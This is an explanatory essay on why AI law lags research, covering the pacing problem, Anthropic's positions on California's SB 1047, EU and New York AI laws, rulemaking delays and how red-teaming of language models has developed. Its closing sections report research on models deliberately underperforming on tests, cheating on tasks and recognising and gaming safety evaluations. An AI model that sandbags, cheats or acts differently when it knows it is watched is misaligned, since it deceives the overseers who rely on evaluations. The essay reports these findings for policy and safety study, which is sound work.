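# Why AI regulation lags behind research, and whether laws can prescribe good red-teaming

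## What is the argument that law can only encourage general good behaviour?

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Legal scholars worried about it in nanotechnology, genetics and the internet, and it now comes up in most debates about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Researchers keep changing how they test models for danger, while legislators take years to change a statute. People who cite the problem usually conclude that a law can require AI companies to behave responsibly but cannot usefully prescribe how they test. Testing is how people find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and if the law cannot define good testing, the companies decide for themselves what it is.

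### Some terms

"Law" covers several layers, which differ in who writes them and how hard they are to change. A statute is passed by a legislature. An agency rule is a binding requirement that a regulator issues under powers granted by statute. A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standards body, and is voluntary unless a law refers to it. Guidance is a regulator's non-binding advice on how to comply. For the lift in a block of flats, a statute might require the owner to keep it safe, and an agency rule might require an inspection every six months. A technical standard would specify the load the cable must bear and how to measure it, and guidance would explain which records inspectors like to see. If an engineer invents a better cable, the standards body has to rewrite the standard, but it can do so without Parliament.

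Any of the binding layers can contain rules or principles. A rule specifies an act to do or avoid, such as keeping to a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A principle sets a goal or quality and leaves the means open, as in "drive with due care". (Legal theorists often call a principle a "standard", which is easy to confuse with a technical standard.) A police officer can quickly check a driver's speed, but deciding whether someone drove carelessly takes judgement and sometimes a court. However, the duty to take care also covers fog, ice and vehicles invented after the law was passed.

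Model evaluation means any structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A driving test, with its set manoeuvres and pass mark, is an everyday counterpart. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers try to make the system fail or cause harm, so that its developers can fix the faults. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where a team of professionals plays the attacker. According to the IAPP's *Emerging trends in regulating generative AI*, red teams for generative AI typically write prompts designed to push a model into harmful or illegal output.

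A legislator could specify a driving test, but red-teaming is harder to specify because red-teamers are paid to try what the developer had not thought of. Tech Policy Press' *No Safety Without Standards* repeats a common description of AI red-teaming as "more art than science", but as a complaint, because without shared practices nobody can compare one model's results with another's.

### Where the worry comes from

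David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the older form of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, companies, customers and whole industries have organised themselves around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

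Genus and Stirling show that Collingridge went on to give practical advice about this dilemma, which people often cite as if he meant it as a reason to despair. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that can be corrected later, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. By that advice, acting in partial ignorance is tolerable, for laws as much as for power stations, as long as somebody can easily undo the mistake.

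Regulation since 1980 has also worked better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension between knowledge and control real but often manageable. Its most striking cases are civil aviation and nuclear power. Nobody could confidently calculate the chance of a rare disaster in such complex systems, yet harm stayed low in most countries. Engineers built in several independent layers of safety, and competent organisations ran the limited number of dangerous facilities. The article puts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the harder cases. General-purpose AI fits that description well, but few companies can build a frontier model, so control is easier than the description suggests.

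The AI debate takes its vocabulary from Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the pacing problem. In his own chapter, Marchant complains that legislators write laws for current technology as though it won't change, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise those laws are getting slower. He saw two possible solutions, which were to slow or stop the science or to make the legal system better at adapting. Judging from history, he thought it highly unlikely that science would be slowed wherever a technology had economic, psychological or military value, so the legal tools had to change.

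Marchant lists nine tools. They include principles-based regulation, in which a regulator sets broad aims and companies work out how to meet them, and self-regulation supervised by an agency. Most of the others would keep the law as binding and detailed as before but make it quicker to revise. Examples are faster rulemaking, specialised courts, independent commissions, compulsory periodic reviews, and sunset clauses, under which a statute expires unless legislators renew it. Someone can therefore accept all of Marchant's diagnosis and still want detailed law.

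Marchant himself has leaned towards non-binding measures. In 2018 he told ASU News, in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, that statutes meant to last twenty years, for a technology that regulators do not yet understand, would "be obsolete in six months". In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recommended soft law for AI: guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that nobody can directly enforce in court. He argued partly that binding law can take too long. Fifteen years earlier he had heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and the United States still had none written for it.

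The same article contains the best evidence against relying on soft law alone. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez had compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure their commitments were met. Marchant admired the approach in stem cell research, where leading journals refuse papers from scientists who have not followed the agreed standards. That works because the journals control publication, which scientists badly want. AI companies don't depend on a similar gatekeeper, and Marchant conceded that following some guidelines would mean giving up profit.

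### The argument applied to AI

Put as a chain of premises, the AI version looks like this:

1. The practice of testing AI models changes fast.
2. Legislatures and regulators revise law slowly.
3. A rule that has gone out of date is useless or harmful. Companies spend their effort on tests that no longer find the danger, or a poor method becomes fixed in place.
4. Therefore law should name only broad categories of conduct, such as "test for catastrophic risks" or "publish a safety plan", and leave the methods to the people who do the testing.

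All three premises have some support. On the speed of testing, Anthropic claims in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that evaluation methods "become outdated within months". The company develops such methods, so it should know, though it offered no measurements. On the slowness of law, Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, pointed to the European Union's AI Act. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, did not define general-purpose AI, and in the last weeks of 2023 negotiators still disagreed about how to handle frontier models. On outdated rules, Andrew Askland's introduction to the Marchant and colleagues volume gives the example of privacy regulation. Its drafters target a particular practice, the practice changes, and the wording no longer covers it.

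Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion does not yet follow, because the premises concern specific rules in a slow-moving layer of law and the conclusion is about law as a whole. The argument must also assume that no layer moves fast enough, including technical standards and agency rules, and that a broad duty produces better testing than a specific but somewhat outdated rule. The speed of research alone cannot establish that second assumption, since a rule requiring a two-year-old test may still catch a careless company that would otherwise have run no tests.

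### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, gave the fullest early statement of the argument in a letter of 23 July about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have bound the company. The bill, sponsored by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a "safety and security protocol", with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. They would also have had to "consider" guidance that state agencies had not yet written. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped to define and enforce the standards, and the state could have sued for large penalties before anyone came to harm. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it.

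The company wrote that enforcement of that kind might suit a mature industry, but that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". It said its own leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a safety framework, a document a developer publishes to say how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Staff still found many ambiguities the first time they applied the policy to a product launch. The company argued that state officials with no first-hand experience of building frontier models could hardly expect to do better, and that there was a substantial risk they would "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe.

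In the letter, Anthropic also worried that safety plans were still "wet clay", and that too much prescription now might lock the industry into poor practices for a long time. This is Collingridge's dilemma applied to regulation itself, because people and habits form around a testing requirement, as they do around a technology, and make it hard to change. Anthropic also had a more practical objection to the bill's demand for precise and reproducible test procedures. Training a frontier model may take several months, and Anthropic thought it impractical to describe every later test in full before training began.

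In place of the bill's scheme the company proposed the following:

- Developers must write and publish a safety plan, but the state does not prescribe or enforce what is in it.
- Before any harm occurs, the state may act only if a developer fails to publish or carry out its plan, makes materially false statements about it, or creates an imminent catastrophic risk.
- If a catastrophe does occur (mass casualties, or more than $500 million in damage), the quality of the plan counts in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer whose plan fell short of best practice, in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, shares the liability even if somebody else misused the model.

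The last item relies on tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by others' carelessness. According to an article on Lawfare, a legal analysis site, the prospect of costly judgments motivates companies to adopt better safety practices before anything goes wrong.

The bill required "reasonable assurance", which is a principle, and as the letter describes it, each developer would write its own protocol. The company's objection was therefore more about who judges the testing, and when, than about test methods being written into law. Its alternative would still need a judge. After a disaster, a court would have to decide whether a developer's plan had fallen short of best practice, which assumes that a public body can tell good testing from bad, at least with hindsight. Hindsight makes that judgement easier, but it is available only after the disaster that the law was meant to prevent.

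Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, because the bill would have imposed costs on it, while a duty to publish a plan would have required little that it was not already doing. That is a reason to check its factual claims, especially the claim that outsiders cannot yet judge this work. But Anthropic also wrote in the letter that the private sector does not have "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively" and that regulation should supply them, so the letter cannot fairly be read as a plea to leave AI companies alone.

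A month later, with the bill partly amended, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to California's governor that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. In this letter of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the speed of progress the "key dilemma" of AI regulation, because fast progress makes regulation urgent but also keeps the methods for reducing risk unsettled. The company proposed "very adaptable regulation", with third-party auditors (outside bodies that check a developer's safety practices), stronger incentives, and duties to have a safety process without prescribed contents. It added that prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years. Its objection to prescription was therefore temporary, and by its own estimate could be reconsidered as early as 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed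 the bill in September 2024.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who invoke the pacing problem may be defending either of two conclusions. The weak one is that statutes should not prescribe test methods, which leaves room for agency rules, technical standards, licensed testers, auditors and courts. The strong one is that no public body can require good testing at any layer of law, so law can only encourage it. Slow legislatures and fast research are decent evidence for the weak conclusion. The strong one also depends on the claim that no public body can recognise good testing soon enough to insist on it, and the speed of legislation has little to do with whether that is true.

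Thierer (2022), in a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, comes close to the strong view. He calls the traditional governance of technological change "difficult and, frankly, unlikely" and treats soft law as the second-best option. His reasons are the speed and complexity of innovation, the nature of legislation, the near-permanence of regulation and the fragmentation of society. Most of these are facts about politics, and they would count about as heavily against regulating aircraft. Yet, as Anthropic points out in an essay on third-party testing, safety standards and testing regimes govern aerospace, as well as food, medicine and cars.

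Others accept the same premises but reach different conclusions. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that existing approaches to legislation "are not going to keep up with this". She proposed that government certify independent companies to do the red-teaming that AI developers now do in-house. The state would then need to know which testers are competent rather than what the latest attack on a model is, and competence probably changes more slowly. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues differ even more from Thierer. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, they name the pacing problem as a central difficulty and conclude that general legal principles are not enough and that AI needs its own governance.

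Anthropic's position has also changed. In comments to the US government, Anthropic (2023) asked for disclosure of evaluation methods in the near term and, in the long term, for "top-down" evaluation standards that an agency could help write. In 2024 and 2025 it argued mainly for published plans and honesty about them. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* held that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" because of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic had given two years earlier as its reason for keeping the state's role small.

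The accompanying proposal, from Anthropic (2026), would require developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would also have to red-team their own security regularly and, within six months of the law's enactment, engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their risk assessment. Policymakers could choose to let an agency seek fines, or a ban on further releases, if the evaluation was missing, rushed or done by somebody unqualified. The proposal does not list the tests to run on a model. It therefore keeps the weak conclusion but gives up the strong one, and it leaves the evaluator to judge what counts as good testing instead of defining it in the statute. This requires enough competent, independent evaluators, and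 the company concedes that a mature supply does not yet exist.

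## How slowly does law move, and why?

The second premise, that legislatures and regulators revise law slowly, is easy to check against the laws that now cover frontier AI in Europe, California and New York. The evidence is mixed, since the European Union took more than three years to produce its AI Act, but New York's legislators amended their law in eleven weeks.

### Three AI laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to add general-purpose models during the negotiations. According to Verfassungsblog, companies were lobbying at the same time to keep the underlying models out of the law altogether. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

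Most of its rules for "high-risk" AI were due to apply two years after that. (High-risk AI means AI used in sensitive areas such as policing, or as a safety component in a regulated product.) By late 2025, the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were not ready, and neither were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, and its preamble cites both problems as reasons. The second date is more than seven years after the Commission's proposal.

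Here the statute was delayed because the technical standards were not ready, even though standards are supposed to be quicker to write than statutes. The postponement is evidence of how slowly standards bodies can work, but it has not itself delayed any testing of frontier models, because it does not affect the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also shows that the EU can change a law quickly when it has to. Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament voted on its amendments in March and the Council announced its final approval on 29 June. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)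 describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. A postponement is presumably easier to agree on than new duties, but the Omnibus also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators justified the ban by what had happened in technology and society since they adopted the Act.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California took another year to enact a successor, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. By then, legislators had changed it significantly at the urging of AI developers, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

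In New York, most of the delay came after the legislature voted. It passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act on it and could use the time to negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that legislators promise to make once the governor has signed. Hochul signed on 19 December. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by governor*, legislators introduced the promised amendment on 8 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this "remarkably rapid". Even so, the amended law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, about eighteen months after the original vote.

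Hochul's stated objection complicates the argument that AI law should stay broad. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor complained that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act into line with California's and gave the state's Department of Financial Services wide powers to write rules, so a regulator can now supply some of the missing detail.

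### How long agency rules take

Whether a regulator would be quicker depends largely on the regulator. The usual example of a slow one is OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, covers the 58 significant standards (OSHA's term for its binding rules) that the agency issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, from first public notice to final text. The fastest took 15 months, and one on scaffolding took 19 years. The auditors found no clear trend, as the average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s and then fell to 91.

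Delays like these can kill people. After a series of fatal dust explosions, the federal Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA write a rule to prevent them. According to a Senate HELP Committee document, OSHA was still struggling through the procedure two years later when sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers.

OSHA is slow even by American standards, so its seven years and nine months is a poor guide to how long a rule normally takes. The auditors found that OSHA took about 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012).

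American legal scholars have argued for decades about how long rulemaking normally takes. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, complained that courts, Congress and the White House had loaded rulemaking with so many procedures, analyses and reviews that agencies were looking for ways round it. This complaint is called the ossification thesis, after the hardening of soft tissue into bone.

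Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked the thesis against the records of the Department of the Interior, which looks after federal land, parks and wildlife. They collected every rule the department put out for public comment between 1950 and 1990. Rulemaking did slow down, as the department finished about 80 per cent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them before 1976 and only about 40 per cent afterwards. But even in the later period it finished 65 per cent within a year and about 90 per cent within two, and it issued over 50 per cent more rules per year than before. Fewer than one in a hundred rules took five years.

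The extra time also let officials respond more fully to the public. In the early period, the National Park Service's final rules averaged 849 words, and a typical one dealt with the public's comments in a sentence. Later rules averaged 4,014 words, partly because officials now had to answer the comments.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had missed much of the delay by timing rules only from the published proposal. Agencies do much of their work before that point, because courts throw out rules whose proposals were inadequate. Pierce cited a study of ninety EPA rules that took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. He also said that the ossification thesis had only ever been about high-stakes, controversial rules, of which there are about a hundred a year, and that the Yackees' data consisted mostly of routine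 ones. He conceded that nobody had studied the high-stakes rules systematically.

Pierce's objections seem right for AI. The OSHA audit supports the objection about timing, since on average only 39 of the 93 months came after the proposal. The Yackees' own figures give some support to the objection about controversy. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60 per cent of its rules on endangered species, which can involve complex science and angry landowners. A federal rule on how to test frontier models would be both technical and controversial, and the companies it bound could afford to challenge it in court.

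Johnson, however, found in *Ossification's Demise* that the EPA generally finished its rules in one and a half to two years, and that those with the heaviest procedural requirements did not take much longer. Johnson also warned that the agency might be avoiding contentious rules. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and concluded that states issue many rules and appear to do so quickly. That is encouraging for New York, where a state department now has the power to make rules, but the survey has the same weakness as the Interior Department data: it covers all rules, and most are probably routine. A fair guess is that a contested testing rule would take a US federal agency several years from scratch, and a state agency less.

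### Why it takes so long

Much of the delay is deliberate. Before a US agency can issue a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, explain its decision and be ready to defend it in court. Despite complaints that this process has ossified, McGarity told a Senate committee that the basic model had "the great virtue" of letting affected people take part directly. In the EU, Parliament and Council both have to agree to a law, and each represents voters in a different way.

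OSHA has to do more than most agencies to issue a rule. It must show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that its remedy is feasible in every industry the rule would affect. If the rule would significantly affect small businesses, OSHA must also consult a panel of them, which its officials say adds about eight months. OSHA hurried the 15-month rule in the audit, which set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. A federal court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not adequately shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels. Labor Department officials told the auditors that the ruling had discouraged them from combining so many limits again.

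None of this is special to AI. The same procedures slow down rules on ladders.

Law also moves slowly because officials often do not know enough about what they regulate. OSHA covers more than eight million worksites, and when its staff research a new rule, they can usually visit only those where the employer agrees. The federal mine safety agency covers one industry, and its inspectors must visit every mine at least twice a year. Its officials told the auditors that these visits help keep their knowledge current.

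The shortage of knowledge is probably worse than usual with AI. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues wrote in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that no US agency was well placed or well funded to audit AI systems, and that experts had not agreed on how to measure qualities such as trustworthiness. Neuillé (2025) compares AI with the internet in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*. Governments understood the internet because they helped fund and shape it. Private companies have built AI almost entirely with private money, and their models sometimes turn out to have unexpected abilities. Regulators therefore have to get much of their information from the companies they regulate, and the companies do not know some of the answers either.

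Still, only a few companies develop frontier AI, so it resembles mining more than OSHA's eight million worksites. Inspectors with a legal right of access and competitive salaries could get to know those companies well. Neuillé considers government AI safety institutes central to closing the gap, and reports that the American one and the EU's AI Office had attracted major companies. Governments can pay for more expertise, but hiring would not settle a question that researchers still dispute.

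Politics explains much of the remaining delay. OSHA's politically appointed heads typically stay for about three years, and new ones tend to change the agency's priorities. In the late 1990s, OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to an ergonomics rule meant to prevent injuries from lifting and repetitive work. A new rule normally gets about five people. OSHA finalized the rule a year after proposing it, but work on other rules suffered, and Congress then annulled the ergonomics rule.

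In New York, Governor Hochul opened the negotiations with a text that Route Fifty calls nearly identical to SB 53, which developers had already softened in California. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that technology companies pressed their views "aggressively" and that this led her to temper the bill. Other industries lobby too. Delay caused by lobbying shows that opponents had influence, but it is poor evidence that law cannot keep up with research, because competent officials might still have been able to write a good testing rule in the time.

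### Does law really trail behind technology?

Some scholars reject the idea that technology advances on its own and law follows. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, has argued since the 1990s that the two shape each other. On this view, law affects how every technology develops. AI companies, for instance, raised money under company law, protect their models as trade secrets and sell access under contracts that limit what customers can claim from them. They also trained their models on other people's writing while courts were still deciding what copyright law allowed. Legislators who leave all this as it is are still making a choice that benefits some people and harms others.

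Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects that "the law can't keep up" lumps together different problems. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) separates four: a new technology may call for a new law, it may be unclear how an old law applies to it, an old law may cover too much or too little, or an old law may no longer serve its purpose. These problems need different remedies, and not all of them require a legislature. If nobody knows whether reasonable care includes red-teaming, a court could settle the question in a single judgment, or a regulator could publish guidance. But no court is likely to create a duty to test every frontier model for biological weapons risks before release, so the speed of legislation matters there.

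General law also applies to a new technology from the first day. Victims can try to sue a careless developer for negligence, and fraud and consumer protection laws already forbid companies from lying to customers about how they tested a model. The American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices dates from 1938 and covers false claims about a chatbot without amendment. Cases in which a user does harm with the developer's model are harder, because courts have rarely had to decide how far the developer is to blame.

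The general duty clause in OSHA's founding statute of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that could kill or seriously injure their staff, even if the agency has no rule on the hazard. When a crowd of about 2,000 holiday shoppers crushed a Walmart worker to death in 2008, OSHA cited the company under this clause. But its officials told the auditors that such cases take a lot of staff time, and that the clause may not be usable when a hazard is just emerging, because they have to prove that the industry recognises it. Negligence law probably has a similar weakness, since courts tend to ask what a careful company would have known at the time. General law therefore applies from the first day, but it gives the least protection against new dangers, which are what people worry about when they discuss the pacing problem.

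Guha and colleagues add that some harms from AI may not need an AI law. They suggest that controlling the laboratories that can make pathogens and the firms that sell the materials might prevent biological attacks better than restricting language models would. They wrote this when it was unclear whether models added much to what anyone could read on Wikipedia. Their advice assumes that models add little, so somebody has to keep testing new models to find out whether that is still true.

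### How much of the delay do lawmakers choose?

The OSHA audit suggests that much of the delay is a matter of choice. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 rules, and those nine took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Congress excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures and may have picked subjects on which people already agreed. But a legislature can also choose to excuse an agency from procedures.

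Legislatures also decide whether an agency has to revisit its rules. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its rules on hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years, taking new technology into account. OSHA's statute has no such requirement. In its first two years, OSHA adopted many existing private and federal standards without the usual procedure, and four decades later the vast majority of the private ones had not changed.

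Pierce gives an older example of what a legislature can do if it drops the safeguards. In 1852 Congress set up a board of inspectors to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but it had no other required procedures, and no court could review what it did, even if a shipowner had a good objection. Within five years it had taken the steps needed to make explosions rarer. More recently, China put new rules on generative AI into force within nine months of ChatGPT's release. The EU's legislators could let the Commission amend more of the AI Act on its own, though Verfassungsblog acknowledges that this would somewhat weaken democratic legitimacy.

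Other delays are harder to fix with legislation. The people writing technical standards for the AI Act had a finished statute and a deadline, but they were still late. The EU changed the deadline in eight months, but changing the law could not produce the missing standards.

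## How fast has red-teaming changed, and what in it has stayed the same?

The argument's first premise is that the practice of testing AI models changes fast. So far, the only support for this has been Anthropic's own claim, but testers have published enough since 2022 for outsiders to check it. Their tools and targets have changed a great deal, while the conditions a red team needs to do useful work have changed much less.

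### Probing chatbots by hand

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew of the practice when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, apart from those who had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

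The best-documented early exercise came two months before ChatGPT. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online, to chat with an AI assistant and make it "behave badly". Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. They produced 38,961 attacks. The assistant ran on several models, and the workers did not know which one they were using, so the researchers could compare safety measures.

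The models are long obsolete, but two of the results still matter to anyone drafting a law. The simplest safety measure was to show the model examples of a helpful and harmless assistant before each conversation. This had worked surprisingly well in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed list of prompts, but it made no discernible difference against live attackers, who were paid amateurs. The safeguard would have passed under a law that required only the fixed test.

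The other result is what Ganguli and colleagues call "poor to fair agreement on what constitutes a successful attack". They took 1,000 of the conversations and had three reviewers rate how far the attacker had succeeded in each. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.32. Reducing the five-point scale to a yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55.

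Crowdworkers also had blind spots. About 50 of them produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and a few reused the same template many times, which let them earn more quickly. When a worker got the model to explain how to build a bomb, the researchers could not be sure the worker knew enough about weapons to judge whether the answer was dangerous or nonsense. The researchers also saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code. They had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and admitted that they did not know how loose the instructions should be.

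### Models that test models

Researchers were already automating the work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) to pick out the offensive replies. The first version wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply.

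The team then trained the question-writing model by rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The best-scoring version succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the same word, because training had settled on one pattern that worked. Anyone judging by success rate would have chosen this version, even though it explored far fewer of the chatbot's faults.

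Perez and colleagues presented automation as a complement to human testers. In a comparison set written by paid people, 36 per cent of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2 to 19 per cent of the machine-written ones, which suggests that the two approaches find different faults. The automated method will also miss any type of harm that its classifier does not recognise, however many questions are generated.

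### Experts, then agents

Crowdworkers and offensive-language classifiers are little use in testing for the dangers that now dominate AI policy. A tester has to know microbiology to judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, and also has to know what the user could already have found in a textbook.

By 2023, companies were recruiting specialists to red-team their models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises on which organisations had published something, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 and Anthropic's on Claude 2. Some teams were hand-picked experts in subjects such as national security, medicine and law. They usually had more time and computing power than crowdworkers, and sometimes got a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Crowdworkers under time pressure went for whatever was easiest to provoke, so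 risks that take longer to probe may have gone untested. But the public learned less from the specialists' work. Anthropic had released its full set of crowdworker attacks but withheld the details of its national-security testing as too sensitive.

The systems being tested have changed even more than the testers. Companies now sell models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer over many steps with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human programmer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that length was about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, it grew 180-fold in just under three years,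 doubling about every five months. *METR Time Horizons* gives a shorter recent doubling time of about three and a half months, down from seven, but cautions that the faster figure could be an artefact.

A reviewer can read a four-turn chat in a minute or two. An agent that works for hours may take thousands of small actions, each harmless by itself, and its persistence gives it more chances to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July, during limited use inside the company, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, began monitoring whole runs, and then restored limited access.

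OpenAI's account is good evidence for the premise, because the company had strong reasons to want its tests to work and they still missed the problem. The account also shows that OpenAI replaced its tests quickly once it knew what to look for. Even so, measurement may be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say so in the second half of the title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

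### Getting a model to show what it can do

As models became more capable, testers had to worry more about elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities so that a test does not understate them. A model that scores badly on a test of biological knowledge may lack the knowledge, but it may also have refused because of its guardrails, been given too little time or poor tools, or underperformed on purpose. Only the first explanation is reassuring, because someone who steals the model or gets around its guardrails might do better than the testers did.

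Perez and colleagues found that the same chatbot's failure rate ranged from under 4 per cent to over 40 per cent, depending on how they searched for failures. A test result therefore reflects the testers' effort as well as the model.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 before release, it tried to rule out deliberate underperformance with two checks, described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In the first, an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was holding back. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and the same check caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks. In the second, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to establish that the results were not misleading. The 2022 exercises had neither check. Both can fail, the first if the model's written reasoning is uninformative and the second if the developer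 is untruthful. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

Outside testers may also lack the computing power to get the most out of a model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. The figure is offhand, but even if it is 100 times too high, an evaluator with an ordinary account would be testing something much weaker than what the company's own staff use.

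### Models that can tell they are being tested

The second difficulty, which hardly came up in 2022, is that models now often recognise when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it had already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

Models often recognise when they are being tested, though researchers measure this in different ways. The news site AlgeriaTech, describing OpenAI's research, reports that GPT-5.2 recognised traditional safety benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) nearly 100 per cent of the time. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found the same ability in several Chinese models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports a score of 60 per cent for one of them, Kimi K2.6.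 Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from near zero to close to the American level in a few months.

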